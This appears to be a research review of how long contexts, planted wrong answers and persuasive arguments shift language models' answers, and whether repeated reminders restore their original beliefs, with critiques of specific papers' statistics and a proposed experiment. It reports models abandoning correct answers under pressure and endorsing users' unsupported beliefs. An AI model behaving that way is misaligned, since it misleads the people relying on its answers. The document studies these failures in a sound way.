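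The user in these tests already knew the right answer. To see what ordinary evidence would do, Tran inserted one sentence found by keyword search in documents about each question. Sentences that contained the correct answer fixed 67–76% of persistent errors in the four models, while those that didn't fixed only 2–12%. Sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78% on questions the models had been getting right. Text on the right topic can therefore lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which is a small-scale version of the problem that a long context creates.

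### What the frozen probe follows

These errors also persisted in the scores of Tran's probe, which followed the answer Qwen2.5 7B kept rather than the correct one. Tran trained the probe on the activations behind each model's first answers to predict whether they were correct, then kept it unchanged for later turns. If the score measured truth, it shouldn't rise when the model repeats an error. But when Qwen2.5 7B repeated a wrong answer after being asked to, the score rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also rose when the model adopted a correct answer from the user.

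Part of this rise is an artifact, because Tran first tested the probe on the questions used to train it. With 200 questions and thousands of activations for each answer, a probe can fit its training labels perfectly, and this one did, with an AUROC of 1.000. Wrong answers then start with scores near 0, so almost any change in the activations will raise them. Correct answers likewise start near 1 and can only fall, which could help explain why the score dropped by 0.35 when a user's wrong answer replaced a correct one.

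Tests on questions the probe had never seen remove most of this problem. In these tests, the score for repeated errors still rose by 0.32 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.20 on Llama 3 8B, but it barely rose on Qwen2 7B. After re-asking, the scores fell on Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, whereas in the original tests the score had risen in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. The evidence that a probe can follow a kept answer instead of a true one therefore comes mainly from Qwen2.5 7B, with some support from Llama 3 8B.

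Other measures of confidence moved in opposite directions on the same answers. When Tran asked Qwen2.5 7B again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, while the probability of the words in its answer rose by 0.14. Neither shift came from new evidence. A researcher could therefore report that re-asking had weakened or strengthened the model's belief, depending on which measure they chose.

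### When a wrong answer appears repeatedly

A wrong answer can appear many times in a long conversation if nobody corrects it. Nam and colleagues use the term "pigeonholing" for the harmful part of the belief shift that results. To create it, they wrote transcripts in which the user asks the same question several times and the assistant gives the same wrong answer each time. In a second version, the user suggests the wrong answer instead.

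The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 spatial reasoning problems and on sets of 50 coding problems that each model had failed on its first attempt. The inserted error was usually the model's own most common mistake, and it was attributed to either the user or the assistant. Averaged over these two versions, accuracy fell by 38% on the spatial problems and 40% on the coding problems. The user's errors lowered accuracy more than the assistant's in coding (45% against 36%), and by about the same amount in spatial reasoning (39% against 37%). For controversial claims, however, the assistant's supposed reply had the stronger effect. An answer presented as the model's own is therefore not always the most influential.

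Repeating the wrong answer did more damage. In three smaller models, one wrong answer lowered accuracy by 10–42% across six sets of multiple-choice questions, and five identical wrong answers lowered it by 24–62%. The researchers picked these wrong answers at random from the available options, so many were answers the model would rarely have given. They also checked which wrong options seven models chose on a set of graduate-level science questions. After two repetitions, 45–87% of the models' errors matched the planted answer, and after ten, 75–99% did. If the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options, about 33% would have matched.

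Repetition also made the models' answers less varied. On questions with four options, entropy is 2 when all four are equally likely and 0 when the model always gives the same answer. Gemma 2 9B averaged 0.86 with no earlier answer in the context, 0.46 after two repetitions and 0 after ten, when all 50 sampled answers to each question were identical. Answers also became less varied when the repeated answer was correct. A model can therefore appear far more certain of an answer because it was repeated in the context, even if the model originally gave it very little probability.

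Nam and colleagues found that a model's initial accuracy on a question was only weakly related to its accuracy after seeing a wrong answer, although they had expected harder questions to be more vulnerable. A model that reliably answers a question correctly in an empty context can still get it wrong when the context contains an error.

### Labels and training

Telling a model that an earlier answer was wrong may not stop that answer from lowering its accuracy. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The researchers showed each model one or two failed solutions and told it to check them before writing its own. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%, and much more in some small models. On one set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5%. The strongest models lost much less. With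 one failed solution, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on another set, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4% on a third.

On most of the tests, clearly telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. The researchers found one reason in a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Even with the warning, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the failed one than the solutions they produced from an empty context. Some models stayed impaired even after correctly identifying the error themselves, while others recovered. Correcting a false reminder later may therefore not fully remove its effect, especially if the reminder contains reasoning as well as an answer. The failed solutions came from a pool of models, so the effect doesn't require a model to believe it wrote the text.

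Training can reduce the damage. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. They added wrong answers to the training prompts, attributed to either the user or the assistant's earlier turns, and rewarded the model when its final answer was correct despite these. They compared this with the same training without the added errors.

Across three small models and two groups of tasks, training with planted errors gave an average accuracy 43% higher than ordinary training when the test prompts contained the assistant's errors, and 60% higher when they contained the user's. Gemma 2 2B, for example, scored 55% on science questions after three planted mistakes. Ordinary training raised this to 71%, and training with planted errors raised it to 88%. Qwen3 4B improved greatly on questions about social situations, but on science and general knowledge it did no better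 than with ordinary training. This training also didn't reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts, because a model that can ignore an error may still be unable to solve the problem.

Neither remedy was designed for accurate reminders, and a model that learns to disregard earlier answers might disregard correct ones too. Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged an earlier solution to be wrong. Its accuracy after one failed solution rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the first set of competition problems, still below the 51.9% it reached with no earlier solution. But it became worse at using correct earlier solutions, even though the training had included examples of when to keep them.

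## Do reminders repeated during a conversation stop drift?

Repeated reminders usually slow drift, the gradual movement of a model's replies away from its original instructions or behavior, but in most experiments they do not stop it. The clearest exception is a reminder that more or less tells the model how to answer the test questions. In nearly all of this research, the reminders repeat a goal, rule or role instead of the model's earlier answer, so the results are indirect evidence about beliefs.

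### Why instructions fade

Interest in repeated reminders goes back to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which studied how long chatbots follow a system prompt, the instructions at the start of the context. Two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talked to each other, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French". At each round, the researchers swapped the latest message for a test question and used a short program to score whether the reply still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, adherence fell significantly within eight rounds. The models also gradually began to follow their partner's instruction.

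Li and colleagues suspected that the cause of drift was attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed about constant within a turn. They tried raising this share from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. They compared this with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, using settings that lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by about the same amount. The attention method worked better in earlier rounds and repetition worked better in later ones, but repetition used up much of the context window.

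Later work suggests attention is only part of the explanation. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a similar boost in a small Qwen model told to answer only in French. The model stayed in French throughout 78% of eight-turn conversations without the boost and 84–91% with it. With 32 conversations per condition, these differences were not statistically significant.

A model's earlier lapses can also make later ones more likely. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, edited the assistant's replies in conversations of up to 50 turns so that they either all followed an instruction or all broke it. The four models they tested were much less likely to follow the instruction at the end if the earlier replies had broken it. This is a reason to remind a model early, before it has lapses to copy.

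### The equilibrium model

If drift kept growing, reminders would have to become stronger or more frequent to hold it back. Dongre and colleagues argue that it levels off instead. At each turn t, they calculate D(t), the KL divergence between the tested model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which has the same conversation and the original goal. They describe its path with a recurrence:

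D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η − δ

Here g is the systematic change in divergence, which depends on the current divergence D; η is random variation; and δ is how much a reminder lowers D. If g is positive when D is low and negative when D is high, D settles around an equilibrium level D*.

To estimate this level, they fit a straight line to the changes from one turn to the next:

ΔD = a + bD

The estimated equilibrium is D = −a/b, where the expected change is zero. If a is 6 and b is −0.5, the equilibrium is 12. A model at D = 16 should change by 6 − 8 = −2, which takes it to 14, and then move to 13 and 12.5.

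A reminder that lowers the divergence by 2 on every turn reduces a to 4 and the equilibrium to 8. The effect of a single reminder fades. If it lowers the divergence from 12 to 8, the next values are 10, 11 and 11.5, so half of the improvement is gone after one turn and seven eighths after three. Under this model, two reminders in a conversation should each lower the divergence only temporarily.

### What the goal reminders achieved

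Dongre and colleagues tested the model on two tasks. In one, a language model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and a formal tone. The user made requests that increasingly conflicted with those rules, such as adding a personal anecdote, and the researchers restated the rules at turns 3 and 6. The other task was the simulated customer conversations, each with two goal reminders.

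The estimated equilibria match the divergence levels in the rewriting task:

| Model | Equilibrium without reminders | Equilibrium with reminders | Slope b without | Slope b with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.96 | −1.25 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 14.8 | 15.7 | −1.05 | −1.01 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 20.4 | 17.6 | −1.43 | −2.44 |

Reminders lowered the estimate for LLaMA 3.1 8B by about 14%. The estimate for the 70B model rose slightly, although Dongre and colleagues describe the shift as consistently downward.

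In the customer conversations, reminders lowered the average divergence of three models by 6–12%. Another model, OpenAI's o1, rated how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal on a five-point scale. In one table, reminders raised these ratings by 0.2 to 0.6 points. In a second table, they raised them by 0.5 to 0.7 points from much lower starting scores. The divergences in the second table are also more than ten times as large as those in the first. The paper does not explain these differences. Both tables show an improvement, so the evidence that reminders helped is stronger than the evidence for how much they helped.

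For most models, divergence fell immediately after a reminder. In some cases it then rose again, as the recurrence predicts when reminders are occasional.

### Is there really an equilibrium?

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as evidence of a restoring force that pulls a model back when it has drifted too far. But a slope of −1 means the expected next value is a, whatever the current value is. Purely random variation around a fixed average produces this slope, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1.

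They also cite rank correlations below −0.7 between the divergence and its next change as evidence of a restoring force. But independent random values, with no restoring force, would also give a correlation of about −0.7, and two of the six reported correlations are weaker than that.

The slope of −2.44 for LLaMA 3.1 8B with reminders implies that each deviation from the equilibrium becomes 1.44 times as large on the next turn, in the opposite direction. The model would then swing more and more widely and never settle at 17.6. The slope probably results from too little data, since eight turns provide only seven changes and the reported correlations are consistent with a sample of seven. The fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is therefore weak evidence of a lasting improvement.

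The paper also gives a bound on how far the divergence can be from its equilibrium:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

In this formula, λ is the fraction of a deviation that carries over to the next turn, ε is the largest random disturbance, and δ̄ is the average effect of the reminders. The bound fails when δ̄ is greater than ε. For example, with λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ̄ = 2 and a starting distance of 4, the right-hand side is 2 at the start, already less than the actual distance, and −1 by turn 2, though a distance can't be negative. Yet this is the case in which Dongre and colleagues expect reminders to lower the equilibrium.

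In the recurrence, a reminder on every turn moves the equilibrium D* itself. The error comes from treating the reminder as shrinking the fluctuations around D*. In a linear version, a constant effect δ lowers the equilibrium by δ/(1 − λ), and the long-run distance from the new level is at most ε/(1 − λ). With the earlier numbers, the equilibrium falls by 2/0.5 = 4, from 12 to 8, even if the reminder's effect is smaller than the noise. Dongre and colleagues call their bound illustrative, and the measurements don't depend on it.

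The choice of reference matters more when asking whether reminders restore beliefs. LLaMA 3.1 8B would differ from GPT-4.1 even on the first turn, before it could drift, so a flat divergence could be a constant difference between the two models. In the rewriting task, the measure also counts a model as drifting when it follows the user's latest request, because GPT-4.1 keeps to the original rules.

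Other evidence suggests that a context's influence can level off. In *AMEL* (2026), models judged an item after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns in which 90% of the verdicts were the same. The resulting bias did not grow with the number of turns. But even when the bias stops growing, a model can remain away from its original position.

### Reminders over longer conversations

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test, with 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four language models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. The researchers measured drift from each conversation's first rating, which reflected the model's own earlier behavior.

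Some conversations received a two-sentence reminder to reflect the persona in the system prompt, and others received the full persona description again, in both cases after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. In another condition, a separate model compared the student's recent behavior with the first rating and wrote specific corrections whenever the difference was large enough. The last column of the table shows how much each method slowed the decline after the second rating.

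| Method | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 27.5 | 7.6 | none |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific corrections | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All the methods slowed drift, but none stopped it. Without reminders, the ratings kept falling until the last turn instead of leveling off. Leins and colleagues suggest that the customer's goal keeps coming up in a customer service conversation, whereas the friend in their conversations never restated the persona.

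The effect of each fixed reminder was brief. With the short reminder, ratings fell by an average of 0.55 points over intervals that included a reminder and by 4.77 points over the others. With the full persona, ratings rose by an average of 0.82 points over intervals that included a reminder and fell by 5.19 points over the others. The intervals without reminders include the steep decline at the start, which exaggerates the contrast. The software removed each reminder from the context after one reply, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last if the reminder stayed.

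More frequent reminders helped only slightly. In separate runs, the average decline between ratings was 2.40 points with five short reminders and 2.66 with three. Waiting to send a fixed reminder until the ratings had already drifted had no clear overall benefit.

The specific corrections worked best, but they had an advantage. The model that wrote them had access to the ratings for all 18 symptoms that later determined the result, so its corrections may have improved the scores more than they improved the portrayal. They also described how the student's behavior had changed, which a prior-belief reminder does not do. The closest equivalent for beliefs would be to tell a model both its original answer and how far its current answer has moved from it.

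*Prompting Against Persona Drift* also cites earlier findings that models can still describe their persona consistently when asked directly, even as their spontaneous behavior drifts. Geng and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions.

Reminders can sometimes reverse drift in measurable behavior. The ratings in the persona experiment sometimes rose after a reminder, and in one example from Dongre and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 8B exceeded a 130-word limit for two turns, then returned to 125 words after the rules were repeated. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that corrections can slow drift but never reverse it, because the earlier material stays in the context and continues to influence later replies. That material does persist and have an influence, but "never" is too strong for measurable behavior. The argument is more plausible as an explanation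 of why such recoveries may not last.

### What the reminder mentions

A reminder of a general goal may do little to keep a specific answer from drifting. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied this in 57 real sessions between people and AI coding agents. To avoid affecting the original sessions, they copied each one at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 3, with 3 for the reserved style of a standard assistant that says it has no preferences.

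After a real session, many models expressed preferences more readily than after meaningless filler of the same length. This shift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and then declined slightly. Its size is uncertain because ratings from five judge models differed even on its average direction.

Ding and colleagues then compared reminders in Claude Sonnet 5. The effect of a reminder that repeated the session's original goal word for word faded over the next hundred or so messages, even when the researchers inserted it every 30 messages. Another reminder stated that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and included a short formatting example. Inserting it once kept the score near the maximum over the same number of messages.

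The successful reminder practically contains the answer to the question about programming languages, while the session's goal is unrelated to that question. A prior-belief reminder also contains the answer to the test question, which gives some reason to expect it to restore that answer. There is less reason to expect it to restore the model's other beliefs, which it doesn't mention.

Part of the effect came from the interruption itself. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.54 without any reminder and 2.91 with the identity reminder. Inserting exchanges of the same form about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions, raised the average to between 1.90 and 2.16.

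The identity reminder also pushed some models well past their baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.47 after filler and 0.83 after the coding session, but 3.00 after the session and the reminder. This is a success by the researchers' measure, because they wanted the model to sound as much like a standard assistant as possible. But it didn't restore the model's earlier behavior, since the score ended up more than twice as far from the baseline as it was after the session alone.

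Placement may also matter. In four Claude models, the identity reminder worked better as a recent exchange with the user than in the system prompt, by 0.15 to 0.43 points. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar experience with OpenDev, a coding agent that followed reminders more often when they were sent as user messages than as system messages. Its developers send a short reminder just before a decision the agent is likely to get wrong, such as whether to run tests after editing code. For a belief, the equivalent moment is just before the model has to answer or act on it.

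### Grounding and confidence prompts

Some repeated prompts are designed to keep a model's judgment steady without mentioning its earlier answer. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested one called periodic grounding, meant to keep an assistant from endorsing a simulated user's unsupported beliefs. In 12-turn conversations with nine user personas, endorsement was 0.55 points lower with periodic grounding than without any intervention, on a scale from −1 to 4.

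A single safety instruction worked about as well as repeated reminders. The difference was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18), so any benefit from repetition was probably small, though nine personas are too few to be sure. The researchers also gave each conversation only one overall score, which can't show whether endorsement stopped growing or just started lower.

Prompts may reduce drift more when they include information about the current conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language increased over long simulated conversations, and that giving the model a score for this language at each turn reduced or reversed the increase. Like the specific corrections in the persona experiment, the score shows the model how far the conversation has drifted.

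Asking a model to rate its confidence can have the opposite effect. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models yes/no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer for up to four turns. After each turn, they checked the model's answer with a separate question, then removed it from the conversation. They expected confidence ratings to help, because people who repeatedly state an attitude often become harder to persuade.

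The ratings lowered average resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. Resistance is the share of questions on which the arguments did not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It fell from 61.1% to 4.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B on hate speech under the standard arguments, but rose from 4.7% to 28.1% for Mistral 7B on medical questions. A model's confidence had usually been falling for several turns before it changed its answer, so the ratings may still be useful as a warning.

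Huang and colleagues suggest that rating confidence may bring out hidden uncertainty, or that the extra task may make it harder for the model to keep its answer. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Unlike a prior-belief reminder, a confidence prompt asks for the model's current confidence, which the arguments may already have lowered, and does not restate the original figure.

Repeating a model's recent statements could strengthen drift. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) used 20-turn conversations with a suggestible simulated user and had models state their assumptions along the way. The assumptions grew more when the earlier statements stayed in the conversation history. This is a reason for repeated reminders to keep quoting the answer the model gave before the long context. Quoting its latest answer may reinforce any shift that has already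 occurred.

Huang and colleagues had more success with a direct instruction to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments. On questions selected because models had previously given way, the instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance from 60.1% to 95.0% and Mistral 7B's from 35.7% to 72.1%, but Qwen 2.5 7B's only from 39.2% to 41.8%. All the arguments in this test were for wrong answers, so a model that ignored every argument would get a perfect score. The results don't show whether the instruction would also make a model reject good reasons to change its answer.

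## Can a reminder restore the probabilities as well as the answer?

A reminder restores a model's original probabilities, and not just its answer, only if it exactly undoes the context's effect on every question. A simple calculation shows how demanding this is.

### An additive model of reminders

For questions with two answers, a simple model adds the effects of the context and the reminder in log-odds:

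log-odds after context and reminder = original log-odds + shift from the context + shift from the reminder

This model assumes, for simplicity, that a reminder has the same effect whatever came before it. The original probability then returns only if the two shifts cancel.

Suppose a language model initially gives "support" a probability of 70%, which is a log-odds of 0.85, and the reminder always adds 2.0. The result depends on how far the context has moved the model:

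| Shift from the context | After the context | After the reminder | Distance from 70% before and after the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 66% | 93% | 4 points, then 23 |
| −1.25 | 40% | 83% | 30 points, then 13 |
| −4.0 | 4% | 24% | 66 points, then 46 |

With the smallest shift, the answer never changes, so the reminder only makes the model overconfident. With the middle shift, which matches the plastics example, the reminder restores the answer but raises its probability above the original 70%. With the largest shift, the model still answers "oppose" after the reminder. This reminder would restore the 70% only if the context had subtracted exactly 2.0.

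The three final probabilities average 67%, so a study that averaged over questions could report almost perfect restoration even though the reminder had restored none of the individual probabilities.

A context can also strengthen the original answer. If a book in favor of the ban added 1.0, "support" would rise from 70% to 86%, and the reminder would then raise it to 98%. Naming the original answer can't correct this kind of shift, because it pushes in the same direction as the book.

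The figure of 2.0 is invented, but Kumaran and colleagues estimated that showing a model its own answer caused a shift of about 1.4. They measured this after dividing the model's scores by a temperature, so the uncorrected shift would be larger. With two answers, dividing by the temperature scales all three terms equally, so it changes the size of the shifts but not whether they cancel.

### Do the shifts really add up?

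The best evidence for adding shifts in log-odds comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Activation steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to make some behavior more likely. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes/no answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning, and steered the model at the same time. They then fitted this formula:

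log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial belief, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98.

This supports the additive model only by analogy, because steering is not a reminder. Under the formula, a reminder could add a fixed amount however long the context is, as steering does, or it could act like one more example and add less as the context grows. With α = 0.5, the first example adds γ but the 101st adds only about 0.05γ. If reminders act like examples, one that works well in a short prompt could do very little after a book-length context.

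The formula also predicts sudden changes in behavior, because a given shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it is near 50%. In the table, the same reminder adds 43 points to a probability of 40% but only 20 points to one of 4%. A reminder may therefore look powerful or useless depending on how far the context has already moved the model's probability.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages, but restoring a model's beliefs has to work on individual questions. They tested only concepts that are either present or absent. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

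Other results give mixed support for assuming that updates are orderly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger pretrained models update more consistently with the theorem. But *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) reports that size alone did not make beliefs more consistent before and after a context grew longer. Further training on code and mathematics did, although models trained this way also made more logical errors.

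A model's original probabilities also don't reliably predict how much the context will shift them. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that mild interference from the context can change even answers that a model gives every time. Two questions with the same original probability may therefore need very different corrections.

### A pull toward the starting point

A reminder could avoid overshooting if it strengthened a pull toward the original belief instead of adding a fixed amount. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) proposes a pull of this kind for discussions between language models. Each model moves partly toward the others' opinions and partly toward a fixed prior of its own, called its anchor. If there is one other participant, whose opinion stays at n, the proposed rule implies that the model's opinion settles at

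x = (αn + βb) / (α + β)

where b is the anchor, β is the strength of its pull and α is the strength of the other participant's pull. If the anchor is 70%, the other opinion is 10% and the pulls are equal, the model settles at 40%. A reminder that tripled the anchor's pull would raise this to 55%. A stronger one would bring it closer to 70%, but never past it.

The latitude experiment is evidence that this doesn't fully explain the effect of reminders, because Gemma's confidence rose about 21 points above its starting level when it saw its own answer, even without opposing advice. The comparison isn't decisive, because the anchor is hidden and may differ from the model's first stated belief. But if it does differ, strengthening the pull toward it would not restore the original probabilities either.

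### Would repeating the reminder help?

If every reminder added 2.0, two of them would cancel a context shift of −4.0. A user could then repeat the reminder until the probability returned to its original value.

Repetition does not seem to add up in this way. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters by repeating the same asserted answer up to 1,000 times after a question. The models' probabilities eventually leveled off. The researchers also proved that this must happen in an idealized transformer with an unlimited context window. Attention takes a weighted average over the text, and once nearly all of the text is copies of one sentence, another copy hardly changes the average.

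The final level depends on the question. Some answers changed after the first assertion, some only after many, and others never. By the same logic, repeated reminders might never restore some answers, while the probability of others might settle well above its original value. The proof does not relate the final level to what the model believed before the context.

Hu and colleagues also used the models' activations to predict whether repetition would change an answer, and were right about 80–86% of the time on average. This accuracy is less impressive because one outcome was very common in many of the tests. For Mistral 7B, the reported scores imply that nearly all the correct predictions were of the same outcome, so always predicting that outcome would have worked about as well. The experiment had no long context before the assertions and did not attribute them to the model.

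### What the answer leaves out

The line "your previous answer was support" is the same whether the model originally gave "support" a probability of 55% or 95%. If the model's previous answer was simply its most probable one, the line doesn't help distinguish between the two. If the model sampled its answer at random, the line is weak evidence for 95%, because the model would then be 1.7 times as likely to answer "support" as it would at 55%.

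Suppose a book lowers both of these probabilities to 40%. To restore them, the same reminder would have to add 0.61 to the log-odds on one question and 3.35 on the other. If it adds 2.0 to both, both probabilities rise to 83%, which is 28 points too high for the first question and 12 points too low for the second.

The model may still be able to recover the probability that the reminder leaves out. If the word "support" brings back the default assistant after a role-play, that probability could come from the model's weights, which haven't changed.

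### Reminding a model of several answers

Several sampled answers contain more information about the original distribution than a single answer. If a model gives "support" a 70% probability, ten independent answers will include seven "supports" on average. A property called the martingale condition is related to whether the model uses such a record sensibly.

Suppose the model samples an answer from its 70/30 distribution, sees that answer, and then answers again. The martingale condition requires the new probability of "support", averaged over the answers the model might have sampled, to remain 70%. If the probability becomes u after "support" and v after "oppose", then

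0.7u + 0.3v = 0.7

The condition holds if u is 76% and v is 56%. A model can therefore satisfy it and still move away from 70% after every reminder, because the condition only rules out a drift on average. A reminder that shifted the log-odds by 2.0 toward whichever answer it named would give 95% and 24%, a weighted average of 73%, which slightly violates the condition.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the condition by having models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all their previous answers visible. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers also tried starting the list with "seed answers", which they had sampled by asking the question normally in separate calls.

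The results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, show that a stable belief can differ from the original one. The last column is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78.0% | 3.04 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 1.52 |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 74.0% | 0.91 |
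| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.88 |

Without seeds, the model settled on a distribution much less accurate than its ordinary one. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the prompt, which told the model to keep answering and included a made-up sequence of letters to show the format. Five seeds brought accuracy back to 78.0%, so the new probabilities were better by that measure, but the large difference in the last column means that they were still not those of the ordinary question.

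The rise from 50% to 78% shows that seeding changed the average final belief, although Kim and colleagues argue that it doesn't. Their argument would hold if the seeds came from the same prompt as the later answers, but they came from the ordinary question. This result is encouraging for reminders, because the seeds seem to have moved the model back toward its usual answers. But there was no long context to overcome, and five samples estimate a probability of 70% only roughly, with a standard error of about 20 points.

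A model that can see its earlier answers may also continue a pattern in them. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six recent models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, ten times in a row. When the probabilities were equal and the models could see their earlier choices, five of the six switched letters in 80–99% of consecutive decisions. When one letter had a probability of one third, Gemma 4 31B chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas random choice would do so in about 12. A model that sees seven "supports" and three "opposes" might choose its next answer to fit the sequence.

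*B-score* (2025) uses this kind of effect to detect bias. It measures how often a model gives an answer across 30 separate conversations, then subtracts how often the model gives that answer in one conversation where its earlier answers are visible. A large positive score means the model gives the answer much less often when its earlier answers are visible, which is the opposite of what a reminder is supposed to achieve.

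### Adding the original probability

A reminder could include the missing probability, as in "you gave support a probability of 70%". No published study appears to have tested such a reminder after a long context. In the closest experiments, researchers tell models to choose answers with stated probabilities, and most models do this badly.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, its single preferred answer changed to B. But when they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

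GPT-4o's error was large. A 70/30 split requires log-odds of 0.85, but the log-odds between its top two options ranged from 3.75 to over 16 across the distributions Jang and colleagues tested. Eight prompts for choosing one answer at a time, including some that asked for step-by-step reasoning, all failed on average.

Training models to follow instructions seems to contribute to the problem. In all three model families the researchers compared, the instruction-tuned version was further from the requested distributions on average than the version without this training. There were exceptions on individual tasks, such as the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B coming within 2 percentage points of a 70/30 split.

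Newer models have the same difficulty. When Foster gave the two letters unequal probabilities, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 decisions. A tool that supplied random numbers reduced Haiku's average error from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1, about what you would expect from exact random choice in a sample of that size. An agent with such a tool could act on "support" 70% of the time, but it would be following the number in the prompt, and its own token probabilities might not have recovered. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) calls this task "probabilistic instruction following" and also reports that leading models struggle with it.

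These failures do not settle the question, because instructing a model to choose at random differs from reminding it of an earlier probability. But they suggest that a reminder of "70%" could lead a model to state 70% again without restoring the probabilities of its answers. The model might also state 70% only because it is copying the reminder.

Reasoning models can at least calculate with a stated probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models explicit starting probabilities and the results of simulated experiments for classifying invented proteins. Recent reasoning models computed the correct updated probabilities, while models without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. The reasoning models could do this because the task specified how likely each result was under each hypothesis, which a political book doesn't do. A model that took 70% as its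 starting probability and then updated on the book would also end up at a different probability, which might be reasonable but wouldn't restore its original belief.

### A direct test

An experiment could test restoration by asking each question in six conditions, each in a fresh conversation:

- with no context;
- after a long context;
- after the same context and a true reminder;
- after the same context and a planted answer;
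- after the true reminder alone;
- after irrelevant text of the same length as the context.

The true reminder would quote an answer from a separate call, so that the transcript contained no other record of it. Conditions without a reminder would include a neutral line of similar length.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Context and no context | The total belief shift |
| Context and irrelevant text | The effect of the context's content, apart from its length |
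| Context with true reminder and context alone | The effect of the reminder after the context |
| Reminder alone and no context | The effect of the reminder when there is no shift to undo |
| Context with true reminder and context with planted answer | Whether the original answer has an advantage over another answer named in the same way |
| Context with true reminder and no context | How far the probabilities remain from their original values |

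The same data would test the additive model, under which the reminder should change the log-odds by the same amount with and without the context. A smaller change after the context would suggest that the reminder works more like one further example. The experimenter could also add the reminder after the irrelevant text to check whether length alone weakens its effect.

The nearest existing experiment, the test of goal reminders by Dongre and colleagues, lacks most of these comparisons.

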